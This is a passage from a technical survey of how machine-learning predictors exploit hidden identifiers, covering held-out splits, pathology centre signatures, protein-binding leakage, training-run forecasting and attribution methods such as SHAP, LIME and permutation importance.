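Pcap-Encoder is the researchers' own network, trained in advance to read packet headers, the unencrypted fields at the start of each packet. The split may not explain the whole difference between the columns, because for the per-flow test the researchers also discarded training packets until every website had about the same number. They report that another per-flow test gave better results without this step.

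Zhao and colleagues tested how much ET-BERT relies on the identifiers in the per-packet split. When they randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets only, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they removed these fields from both the training and test packets, a newly trained ET-BERT reached 52.2%. So the network could learn something from the other fields, although they suspect that some of these also reveal which flow a packet belongs to.

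ET-BERT's developers had already removed the part of the packet that contains the IP addresses, but the problem remained. Zhao and colleagues found the same with a random forest, a simpler predictor that combines many decision trees. On the per-packet split, it got 98.9% right with IP addresses and 92.6% without them.

On the per-flow split, IP addresses mattered much more. Removing them lowered the random forest's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is averaged here over the websites, from 78.0% to 39.4%. This is presumably because the same server, and so the same IP address, recurs in new flows, while a sequence number is specific to one flow. Whether a predictor should use the address depends on whether it has to work after a website moves to another server.

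### Hospitals in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, stained to make the cells visible. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on many images of these slices. They turn an image into a list of numbers, which developers use as input for diagnostic predictors. *Biased data, biased AI* lists many things that can identify the hospital an image came from, including how the hospital processes and stains the tissue, which scanner it uses and how it compresses the images.

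de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on small patches of slides from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. A linear classifier that received only a foundation model's numbers identified the centre for 93% to 99% of patches, depending on the model. It identified the cancer type for only 69% to 83%.

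The researchers also measured which of the two matters more for how similar a foundation model makes two patches. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar numbers. Their robustness index is:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all patches. An index above 1 means that similar patches share a cancer type more often than they share a centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74.

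They then predicted each patch's cancer type as the most common type among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours that had caused wrong predictions. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

In a larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 foundation models on slides from 34 centres. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the centre of most patches could be recovered from the numbers each model produced. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877 from an earlier version of the study, with no model fully robust. Standardising the slides' colours and correcting the models' numbers for the centre did not eliminate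 the loss of accuracy across centres.

analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes one consequence. A predictor classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had previously sent almost only healthy ones.

### Why a recoverable identifier is only a warning

A hidden identifier becomes a shortcut only if it can be recovered from the input, it predicts the outcome in the training data, and the predictor has learned to use it. A recovery test checks only the first condition, and the table of outcome rates by source checks the second. If every hospital has the same mix of diagnoses, the hospital alone doesn't help predict the diagnosis, although differences in staining can still make the predictor less accurate.

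A model may not use an identifier even if that identifier predicts the outcome. Suppose a network represents each slide by two numbers, one that depends only on the hospital and one that depends only on the tumour. Another model could identify the hospital perfectly from these numbers, but a predictor that uses only the tumour number would give the same diagnosis whichever hospital the slide came from.

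The foundation models show that a recovery score is a poor measure of how much a model uses a field. The linear classifier identified the centre for similar shares of patches, 95.7% with Virchow2 and 99.3% with Phikon-v2. Yet similarity depended more on cancer type than on the centre in Virchow2, and far more on the centre than on cancer type in Phikon-v2.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that a diagnostic predictor could ignore the hospital. Hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the numbers that reflect the hospital probably also reflect the disease. The nearest-neighbour predictor had misclassified some patches because of similar patches from the same hospital. A linear predictor of cancer type also tended to get these patches wrong, although it could in principle have learned to ignore the hospital. This suggests that the hospital influenced the linear predictor too, but the patches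 may just have been hard to classify.

Failure to recover an identifier is also weak evidence that it is absent, because a better model might succeed. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite a test by Liu and He in which 20 human experts identified the source of 45.4% of the images from the three web collections, while the network identified 84.7%.

To show that a predictor uses an identifier, researchers have to change the identifier and see whether the predictions change. The ET-BERT experiment did this by randomising three fields in the test packets and leaving everything else unchanged. Real connections also start from random numbers, so the drop to 19.5% plausibly indicates how the trained network would perform on connections that were not in its training data.

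## Splitting the data so that whole entities are unseen

Randomising a field in the test data, as in the ET-BERT experiment, only works if the auditor knows which field to change. Developers can also keep whole entities out of the training data and measure accuracy on those entities alone. This exposes reliance on identifiers that nobody has found yet, because the predictor can't have memorised outcomes for entities it wasn't trained on. In the worked example on variance, the name-only predictor's score falls from 0.56 to about zero under such a split.

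### Five ways to divide the data

| Split | What training and test sets can still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | Entities, families and sources | The predictor works on further records of the same entities |
| Held-out entities | Families and sources | It works on new entities from the same sources |
| Held-out families | Sources | It works on new entities with no close relatives in the training data |
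| Held-out sources | Whatever the sources have in common | It works at a new hospital, laboratory or developer |
| Later dates | Often entities, families and sources | It works on future cases, if conditions keep changing in similar ways |

To hold out entities, developers randomly assign each entity, with all its records, to the training, validation or test set. If the validation set, which they use to choose between models, shares entities with the training set, they will choose the model that memorises best and discover this only in the final test.

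A family is a group of near-copies, such as two molecules that differ by one atom or two versions of an AI model. Developers choose a measure of similarity and a threshold, link every pair of entities above the threshold, and keep each linked group on one side of the split. If the threshold is too loose, chains of links can join most of the data into one group, and if it is too strict, close relatives end up on both sides. Usually no threshold is obviously correct, so it helps to report results for several.

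Each row of the table is usually stricter than the one above it. However, if two laboratories have measured the same protein, holding out one laboratory still leaves that protein in the training data. A split by date has the same weakness, since a patient who returns after the split date appears in both the training and test data. Developers can fix this by also removing the test entities from the training data. For a pretrained language model, the relevant date is its training cutoff.

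The right split depends on the cases the predictor will be used on. Varoquaux argued that a tool that follows known patients should be tested on their later records. If a company sells the same tool to other clinics, it should test the tool on clinics held out of the training data. In drug discovery, a new target protein often has little data, so *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) tests predictors on splits that simulate targets with few known structures and measurements. If a predictor has several uses, its developers should report a score for each.

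### When the input is a pair

Some predictors take a pair of entities as input and predict, for example, whether two proteins interact. A test pair can be new even though both of its members appear in training pairs. *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) sorts test pairs into three classes: C1, where both proteins appear in the training data; C2, where only one does; and C3, where neither does.

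Suppose there are nine proteins, which form 36 possible pairs, and the training set consists of eight pairs that involve six of the proteins. Of the remaining 28 pairs, 7 have both proteins in the training set (C1), 18 have only one (C2) and 3 have neither (C3). So most of the pairs a user might ask about include a protein that is absent from the training set.

A random split of the known pairs hides this because a well-studied protein appears in many pairs, at least one of which almost always lands in the training set. In the yeast and human data that Park and Marcotte used, C1 made up more than 99% of every random test set. Among the roughly 240 million possible pairs of human proteins, C1 makes up only 19.2%, while C2 makes up 49.2% and C3 31.6%. One would expect these shares if about 44% of human proteins had a well-supported known interaction, since 0.44 × 0.44 is about 0.19.

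Park and Marcotte tested seven prediction methods of different types, and all seven performed significantly differently across the classes. Suppose a method is right on 80% of C1 pairs, 65% of C2 pairs and 55% of C3 pairs. A random split would give an accuracy of about 80%, but the method would be right on only about 65% of all human pairs. Park and Marcotte recommend reporting each class separately. Drug-protein pairs fall into four classes, because it matters which of the two is known. A random split is fine for someone who only wants to fill in missing pairs among proteins already in the data.

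Predictors do better on familiar proteins partly because of how researchers build the datasets. *Benchmark Evaluation of Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction Algorithms* explains that the interacting pairs come from real networks, in which a few "hub" proteins have very many partners. Researchers usually create the non-interacting pairs by combining proteins at random. Hubs are therefore much more common among the interacting pairs, and a predictor can score well by learning which proteins are hubs.

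### Predicting binding from the number of records

In *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in models that predict whether a small molecule binds to a protein. They examined DeepPurpose, a neural network that takes the molecule's chemical structure and the protein's amino acid sequence as input. Its training data covered 10,416 molecules and 1,391 proteins. Of the molecules, 3,084 had only positive records, 6,539 had only negative ones and 793 had both. For 92% of the molecules, a model could therefore label every training record correctly by recognising the molecule alone.

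The researchers computed a "degree ratio" for each molecule and protein:

degree ratio = positive records / all records

A molecule with one positive and two negative records has a ratio of 0.33, which is the value target encoding would supply. DeepPurpose does not receive this ratio as an input, but its predictions for proteins had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the proteins' ratios. Proteins and molecules with more records also tended to bind more strongly, so the number of records was informative too.

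For comparison, Chatterjee and colleagues used a model that uses only the number of positive and negative records for each molecule and protein, not their structures. The table gives the AUC of both models.

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Record counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Both members seen | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Only the molecule seen | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Neither seen | 0.61 | 0.50 |

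On the random split, DeepPurpose did no better than a count of records. When both members of a pair were new, the counts were useless and DeepPurpose was only somewhat better than guessing, with an uncertainty of about 0.07 in its score. The third row shows that holding out only the proteins is not enough, because the predictor can still recognise the molecule, and the record counts alone score 0.77. A newer network, MolTrans, scored 0.95 on pairs whose members had both been seen and 0.57 on pairs where neither had.

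The researchers also shuffled the structures, so that each molecule and protein kept its binding records but received the structure of another. DeepPurpose's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. A wrong structure contains no useful chemistry, but it still distinguishes one molecule from the next, which was presumably enough for the network to predict binding. Because the structure itself works as a hidden identifier, removing the molecules' names would not have helped.

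### Near-duplicates in binding data

Keeping test entities out of the training data does not help much if the training data contain near-copies of them. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) studied predictors of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Developers usually train these predictors on PDBbind, a database of protein structures with a molecule attached, and test them on the CASF benchmark.

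The researchers compared every training complex with every test complex by the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the molecule and the molecule's position in the protein. Nearly 600 pairs were very similar on these measures and had similar binding strengths. These pairs involved 49% of the test complexes.

To find out how much this could help a predictor, they wrote a lookup procedure that does no learning. For each test complex, it finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their binding strengths. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published neural networks. A version that compared only the molecules and ignored the protein reached 0.707. A lookup like this takes little compute on almost any dataset, and a predictor should clearly beat its score before anyone concludes that the predictor does more than match similar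 examples.

Graber and colleagues then built a filtered training set, CleanSplit. They removed the 4% of training complexes that were too similar to a test complex, and another 7.8% to break up clusters of similar complexes within the training data. They retrained two networks, Pafnucy and GenScore, that had both scored well on the original benchmark. Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model tested on the full benchmark when trained on the original data, but did little better than the lookup when trained on CleanSplit. GenScore's performance fell much less, a difference the original benchmark could not show.

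The drop for Pafnucy is strong evidence of matching, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, CleanSplit is smaller than the original set, and removing the same number of complexes at random would show how much that matters. Second, the filter removes a similar training complex only if its binding strength is close to that of the test complex. Graber and colleagues keep similar complexes with different strengths because a model can learn from them which small changes matter. But the close relatives left in the training data therefore tend to differ from the test complex in binding strength, which could make the test harder than if there were no close relatives. The lookup still reached a correlation of 0.653 after filtering, but this need not be leakage, since similar molecules often bind similarly.

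In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) combined two of the splits. They divided PDBbind so that similar proteins and molecules did not appear on both sides, then added a separate test set of structures deposited since 2020.

### Forecasting training runs

Predictors of AI training runs have a similar problem with related runs. When developers train an AI model, they log a curve of how its error, or loss, falls over time. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and tested how well different methods forecast them. Each method normally receives the first 20% of a run's curve, and sometimes the run's settings, and predicts the loss at eight later points.

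Losses from different projects are not on the same scale, so the researchers divide each forecast's average error by the error from simply repeating the last observed value. They then combine these ratios into a skill score:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

In one example, a forecast has an error of 0.05 on one run and repeating the last value has an error of 0.20, so the ratio is 0.25. On another run the errors are 0.30 and 0.20, so the ratio is 1.5. The geometric mean of the ratios is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, and the skill is 1 minus that, or 0.39. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value scores below 0. The full calculation averages within each group of runs first and then across groups, so that a group with many runs does not dominate.

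Developers often train a sweep, which is a set of many runs that differ only in a few settings, such as the learning rate or model size. To group these runs, Zhao and colleagues remove the random code at the end of each run's name and replace every number with a placeholder. For example, "recipe-width768-lr4" and "recipe-width1024-lr2" would both become "recipe-width#-lr#". All runs with the same reduced name form one sweep family. If a project doesn't give its runs meaningful names, the researchers compare the runs' settings instead, ignoring those that a sweep typically varies.

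They then tested three predictors on the same 300 pretraining and fine-tuning runs under three conditions. The training data either included other runs from the test run's sweep, excluded its whole sweep family, or excluded everything from its source. One predictor was NCPL, a neural network built to predict training results, and they retrained it on their own collection. The other two use only the shape of curves.

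| Predictor | Sweep seen | Sweep held out | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Average of the five most similar curves | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Average of all training curves | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

For comparison, LC-PFN, a curve-fitting network that was not trained on any of these runs, scores 0.62. Its ranking depends on the split, because all three predictors do better than it when they were trained on runs from the test run's sweep and worse when they were not.

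NCPL's drop from 0.79 to 0.28 shows that it was interpolating between sibling runs. The drop can't come from reliance on run names, because NCPL's inputs are numeric settings, the start of the curve and the point to be predicted. The procedure that averages similar curves also loses much of its skill, although it uses neither names nor settings. Interpolation can help a laboratory fill gaps in a sweep it has already started, but it helps little with a new kind of run.

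NCPL does better without the whole source than without only the sweep family, mostly because of noise in training. For three of the five groups of test runs, the training data for the two conditions were identical, because the collection contained nothing else from those sources once the researchers had removed the test sweeps. The two trained networks still differed a lot, with errors of 0.191 and 0.094 on one group of fine-tuning runs. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the two networks' errors in these three groups, the skill was 0.37 without the sweep family and 0.39 without the whole source. Training noise does not explain a drop as large as the one from 0.79, but a smaller difference between two splits means little if each score comes from a single trained network.

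A family split also depends on knowing which entities are related. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small language models as forecasters on collections of 918 to 8,727 public runs. While gathering records for the largest collection, they found that 22 runs in two of the earlier collections were connected to test runs through a chain of related sweeps. Retraining without these 22 runs changed the forecasters' skill by at most 0.022. Under a much broader definition of relatedness, 462 of the 918 runs in the smallest collection were linked to a test run, although many of these links were based only on broad family names.

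Later data can help settle such doubts. One of the study's forecasters scored 0.72 on 129 runs that new owners had created after it was trained, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN and 0.74 for the large language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Leftover links are therefore unlikely to explain much of this forecaster's skill.

### Could the lower score come from underfitting?

Holding out the sweep families removed 1,654 of the 2,017 runs available to train NCPL. One group had 100 test runs but only two remaining training runs. A predictor can do badly under these conditions simply because it has too little relevant data.

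Saeb and colleagues recommended splitting medical data by person, but Little and colleagues objected that this might understate how well a classifier trained on all the patients would work. Suppose a disease takes several forms and only one of a study's 20 patients has a rare form. If that patient is in the test set, the training data contain no example of the rare form. A random split would put some of that patient's records in the training set, so the classifier could learn it. On this view, a classifier may score lower on a split by person because it underfits, meaning that it has not learned the full pattern, and not because it can no longer gain by recognising people.

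The gap alone cannot decide between these explanations. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, developed a test that can, based on the person-by-person shuffling of diagnoses described earlier. It works as follows:

1. Split the records at random, so that people have records in both the training and test sets.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people. All of one person's records get the same new label, in both sets.
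3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training labels, and measure its AUC on the test records with their shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times, and compare the resulting AUCs with the AUC for the true diagnoses.

A classifier can predict the shuffled labels only by recognising people, so a median AUC well above 0.5 means that it can identify people from their records well enough to inflate a score from a random split. An underfitted classifier would stay close to 0.5. The share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as that for the true diagnoses is a p-value for whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease.

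To check whether a median slightly above 0.5 is due to chance, the researchers also shuffle the measurements between records, which breaks their connection to particular people, and recompute the median. They repeat this 1,000 times with 300 label shuffles each. That requires training 300,000 classifiers, so they give a quick approximation for when the median is far from 0.5.

The researchers first tried the method on simulated data for 20 people. In one simulation, the disease had no effect on the measurements, but each person's consecutive records resembled one another. The AUC was 0.80 with a random split and 0.57 with a split by person. The median AUC for shuffled labels was 0.77, so recognising people accounted for almost all of the random-split score. When the researchers added a real disease effect, the AUC was 0.97 with the random split and 0.95 with the split by person. None of the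 10,000 shuffles did as well as the true labels, so the classifier had learned the disease effect, although the records still identified people.

The Parkinson's voice recordings described earlier gave a result like the first simulation's. Results were more mixed for a test in which the same number of people tapped on a phone screen. With a random split, the shuffled labels again scored well above 0.5, but only 1.4% of shuffles scored as high as the true diagnoses, so the classifier had learned something about the disease. With a split by person, 5.5% of shuffles did, and the results varied much more between splits. Chaibub Neto and colleagues think some underfitting was likely here. When they used 290 people with fewer recordings each, the classifier detected the disease much more reliably under the split by person.

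Little and colleagues were right that a split by person can suffer from underfitting, but underfitting alone does not explain the gap in these data. Including more people improved the results for the tapping test, but for the voice recordings, even 240 people were not enough for the classifier to detect the disease under a split by person.

The test shows how well a classifier can do by recognising people when there is nothing else to learn. With the true labels, the same classifier might rely more on signs of the disease, so the median does not measure how much of the original score came from recognition. The test also does not detect confounding with a trait such as age, which is why the researchers matched the patients and healthy people by age. It applies directly only when each entity has a single label, so it would need changes for training runs or daily blood pressure.

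Developers can also control for the amount of data by training two models on equally many records and testing both on the same records. One training set includes other records of the test entities, and the other replaces them with records of different entities. Using the same test records matters because test sets differ in difficulty. For example, one of Zhao and colleagues' trained forecasters scored 0.68 on validation runs from held-out sources and 0.24 on a different set from held-out families, but this gap does not mean that a new source is easier than a new family.

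### Held-out data that share the shortcut

A predictor can also do well on held-out data for the wrong reason. In the KDD Cup, the ID ranges still helped on held-out patients. Even data from a different source can contain the same shortcut. For example, if most developers call their small AI models "mini", a predictor that relies on this word will also work on models from a held-out developer.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied this problem in models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting words from a text. Researchers often test such models on other question-answering datasets and treat a good score as evidence that the model does not rely on shortcuts.

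The researchers examined five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. None involves recognising a name from the training data. For each shortcut, they divided the SQuAD test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much accuracy fell on the second group. They then ranked the models by average reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with the one from each test dataset, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

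The ordinary SQuAD test had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking by shortcuts. Among the outside datasets, TriviaQA had a higher correlation, above 0.8, but SearchQA reached only 0.25 and Natural Questions 0.09. So two of the five outside tests were much worse at revealing shortcuts than the SQuAD test, which used the same kind of data as training. These correlations come from a small set of models, but the differences are large.

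Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on each dataset to find out whether the datasets contain the same shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15% to 16% of their accuracy on questions where the shortcuts did not work, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. TriviaQA and SearchQA therefore contain the shortcuts too, and a model that uses them can score well on those datasets. However, a dataset with strong shortcuts is not necessarily a poor test, since TriviaQA had them and was still the best at revealing them.

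For identifiers, developers can check this by running the fields-only test described earlier on the held-out data. If the fields alone still predict better than guessing, a good score for the full predictor does not rule out that it relies on them.

### How many entities to hold out

A test set with thousands of records can contain very few entities. Suppose a predictor's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its average accuracy over five held-out hospitals has a standard error of about 4.5 points, no matter how many patients each hospital contributes. With 50 hospitals, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

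The problem is worse for small medical studies. If a classifier gives each person one score and has learned nothing, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

√((n + 1) / (12 × sick people × healthy people))

where n is the total number of people in the test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues held out half of their 22 people. With five sick and six healthy people, the standard deviation is 0.18, so a useless classifier could easily score anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85. With 120 people, half of them sick, it is 0.05. This is why a split by person can give a poor result in a small study even when the classifier works, and a good one when it does not.

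To get accurate error bars, developers should resample entities instead of records. They draw entities at random with replacement, take all the records of each, recompute the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. If entities come in families or from a few sources, developers should resample the families or sources instead. Repeating the random split, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did 30 times, shows how much the result depends on the split, but it doesn't add new people to the data.

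With only a handful of sources, the resampled range is unreliable, so it is better to hold out each source in turn and report every score. In Zhao and colleagues' data, one group of 100 fine-tuning runs came from a single sweep. A forecaster's average error on those runs describes its performance on only one unfamiliar sweep, however precisely that average is known.

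## Using attribution to find reliance on names

A lower score on held-out entities suggests that a predictor relies on something that doesn't carry over to them, but it doesn't show which input field is responsible. Attribution methods assign each field a share of the credit for a single prediction or for the predictor's overall accuracy. If a predictor relies on a name, the name should get a large share.

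### How four methods assign credit

*Permutation importance* is the drop in a predictor's score when the auditor shuffles one field's values between records. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) explains that shuffling breaks the link between the field and the outcome, so accuracy falls if the predictor relied on that link.

importance = score with original values − score with shuffled values

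In the worked example on variance, the predictor with both inputs had an R² of 0.78 on new records of known entities. After the auditor shuffles the names, each prediction is missing the right entity's effect and includes a wrong one, which adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the error and lowers R² to −0.42. Shuffling the content adds only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The importance is therefore 1.20 for the name and 0.40 for the content. These are not shares of the variance, since the first is larger than the total variance. The proofs in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) include the same doubling for linear models.

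To detect reliance on names, the auditor needs new records of entities that were in the training data. For an unknown entity, this predictor uses the overall average whatever the name is, so shuffling unknown names does not change its predictions.

*Shapley values* divide up a single prediction. The method reveals the fields one at a time and notes how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the change depends on which fields are already known, it averages over all possible orders:

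credit of a field = average, over all orders, of the change when that field is revealed

Suppose a predictor of AI benchmark scores gives 50 with no information about a model, 70 with only its name, 60 with only its description and 72 with both. The name adds 20 points if it is revealed first and 12 if it is revealed second, so its credit is the average, 16. The description adds 10 or 2, so its credit is 6. The credits add up to the full change of 22 points. Ten fields can be revealed in 3,628,800 orders, so software such as the SHAP package uses approximations or faster formulas for particular types of predictor. Hiding a field usually means filling in values from other records.

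*LIME* approximates the predictor near one input with a simple linear model. For a text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies with random words deleted and run the classifier on each. They then choose the linear model's weights, one per word, to minimise

sum over copies of: similarity to the original × (classifier's output − linear model's output)²

Suppose a classifier gives a post containing "Posting" and "God" a 90% probability of being about atheism. The probability falls to 40% without "Posting", rises to 95% without "God" and is 50% without either. If all four versions counted equally, the weight of "Posting" would be the average of the two drops in probability from deleting it, (50 + 45) / 2 = 47.5 points. The weight of "God" would be (−5 − 10) / 2 = −7.5 points.

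*Integrated gradients* is for neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. It can be close to zero when the network is already confident, even if the input is the reason for that confidence. The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a blank image, to the actual input:

credit = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path

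For example, let x be the strength of a name's signal, from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the actual record, and let the output be 2x − x². The gradient is 2 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1, even though the name has raised the output from 0 to 1. The average gradient over four evenly spaced steps (x = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) is 0.75, and over 100 steps it is 0.99, close to the correct credit of 1.

### E-mail headers and a photographer's tag

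Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labeled online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset as about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

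To check whether the classifier had learned the subject, they collected 819 web pages about each of the two topics. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, against 50% for guessing. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the suspicious words by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the first on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%. The low scores on web pages are weak evidence that the classifiers relied on those words, because web pages differ from posts in other ways. The second classifier's higher score on the same pages is stronger evidence.

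*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, based on statistics of local image patterns, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both found horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the older classifier. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a model until every pixel has a score. In some horse pictures, the network's credit went to the horse and rider, while the older classifier's went to the bottom left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About 20% of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

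The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled the car a horse. The tag could therefore determine the older classifier's prediction, but the researchers edited too few pictures to tell how often it did.

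Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the older classifier's credit maps for horse pictures by similarity. The classifier relied on the tag in two of the four groups, on the horse and rider in another, and on hurdles and other signs of show jumping in the last. Grouping the neural network's maps in the same way exposed a flaw that they had missed when looking through them by eye. The developers had filled in the borders of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue sky. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by these borders, and changing the filling strongly affected its output.

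### Fields with many distinct values

Some methods overstate an identifier's importance. A decision tree repeatedly splits the records in two, each time choosing the split that best separates the outcomes. *Impurity importance* adds up how much the splits on each field improve this separation. Most random forest software reports this measure by default.

A field with more distinct values has more possible splits, so one of them is more likely to look good by chance. A field with k unordered categories can be split into two groups in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 524,287 for twenty. Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 records with one continuous field and four fields with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Impurity importance strongly favoured the fields with many values when no field was informative. It also failed to identify the two-category field when that was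 the only informative one, even with outcome rates of 30% in one category and 70% in the other.

Permutation importance was correct on average but varied more for fields with many categories. In a standard random forest, it ranked the informative field first in 93% of simulations when the outcome rates were 30% and 70%, but in only 19% when they were 45% and 55%, about the same as picking one of five fields at random. Strobl and colleagues also used a forest that chooses fields by a statistical test and samples records without replacement. It identified the informative field in 99% of simulations with the first pair of rates and 37% with the second.

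Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID number. The ID number got a sizable impurity importance, even after he shuffled the numbers at random. It also got non-zero SHAP values. Permutation importance did not have this problem, because it used records that each tree had not seen in training.

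The difference comes from measuring importance on the training data, where memorisation improves the score. In the earlier example of target encoding, with nine records per category and outcomes that are pure noise, the category averages have an R² of 0.11 on the training records. Shuffling them lowers it to −0.11, so the encoding appears to have an importance of 0.22. On new records, R² is −0.11 both before and after shuffling, so the importance is zero.

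However, the SHAP values for the passenger number did reflect a real influence on the forest's output, because the forest had split on the number and changing it could change a prediction. SHAP measures this influence whether or not it makes predictions more accurate. An auditor should want to know about both influence and accuracy, because an ID that changes predictions without improving them is a fault in the predictor.

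*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) reports that the problem gets worse in deeper trees for both impurity importance and SHAP. Several corrections compare the training records with records left out of each tree. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) instead penalises fields whose apparent importance is unstable, which requires no new data or retraining. The penalty reduced the importance assigned to uninformative fields with many values, but the paper does not claim to remove the bias completely.

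### Copies of the same identifier

Attribution can also hide reliance on an identifier. Datasets often contain the same identifier several times, for example in an ID column and in file names. Suppose a linear predictor gives equal weight to five such copies, which together raise a prediction by 20 points, while the content raises it by 10. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 4, so the content ranks first among the fields, although the identifier's total effect is twice as large.

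The auditor can correct this by treating the five copies as one field and revealing or hiding them all together, so that the group gets the full 20 points. *groupShapley* (2021) calculates Shapley values for such groups. If nobody knows which fields belong together, the auditor can group strongly correlated fields, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) does before adding up the Shapley values within each group.

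Permutation importance understates reliance on the copies even more. In the worked example, shuffling the name lowered R² by 1.20. If the predictor spreads its reliance equally over five copies, shuffling one of them shifts each prediction by a fifth as much. Squaring makes the added error about 25 times smaller, so R² falls by about 0.05, roughly an eighth of the drop for the content. To get the full 1.20, the auditor has to shuffle all five copies together, so that each record receives all five from the same other record. In the ET-BERT experiment, the researchers likewise randomised all three suspect fields together.

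### Shuffling creates impossible records

Shuffling can also combine values that never occur together. A man's record may get the ID of a patient at a maternity clinic, or an AI model called "mini" may get a trillion parameters. The training data contains no such records, so the predictor's output for them may be arbitrary. A large drop in accuracy can therefore reflect how unusual the new records are as well as how much the predictor relies on the field.

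Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that ordinary permutation importance favours correlated fields, and proposed a conditional version that shuffles values only among records that are similar in other respects. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer three further alternatives that reduce or eliminate the problem.

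Conditional shuffling can miss a predictor's reliance on an identifier. If height, year of birth and postcode together single out a patient, the only records similar in all three belong to that patient. Shuffling the patient's ID among them changes nothing, so the ID gets an importance of zero however much the predictor relies on it. An auditor can learn more by also running unrestricted shuffling. If only the unrestricted version shows a large drop in performance, either the other fields identify the patient or the predictor is reacting to impossible records, and the auditor needs further tests to tell which.

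### Tests with planted words and names

Attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the name "eastwood" the most credit of any word, two others give it the least, and integrated gradients gives it a middling amount. We can't tell which method is right because we don't know how the classifier used the name.

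They therefore planted shortcuts whose effect they could verify. They added artificial words to copies of real texts and let these words determine the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, the word did so only if a second word was present, or the label depended on the order of two words. The altered copies made the training sets 20% larger. The resulting classifiers got at least 99.7% of purely artificial test cases right, while classifiers trained on the original texts got 50%, so the first group must have used the planted words.

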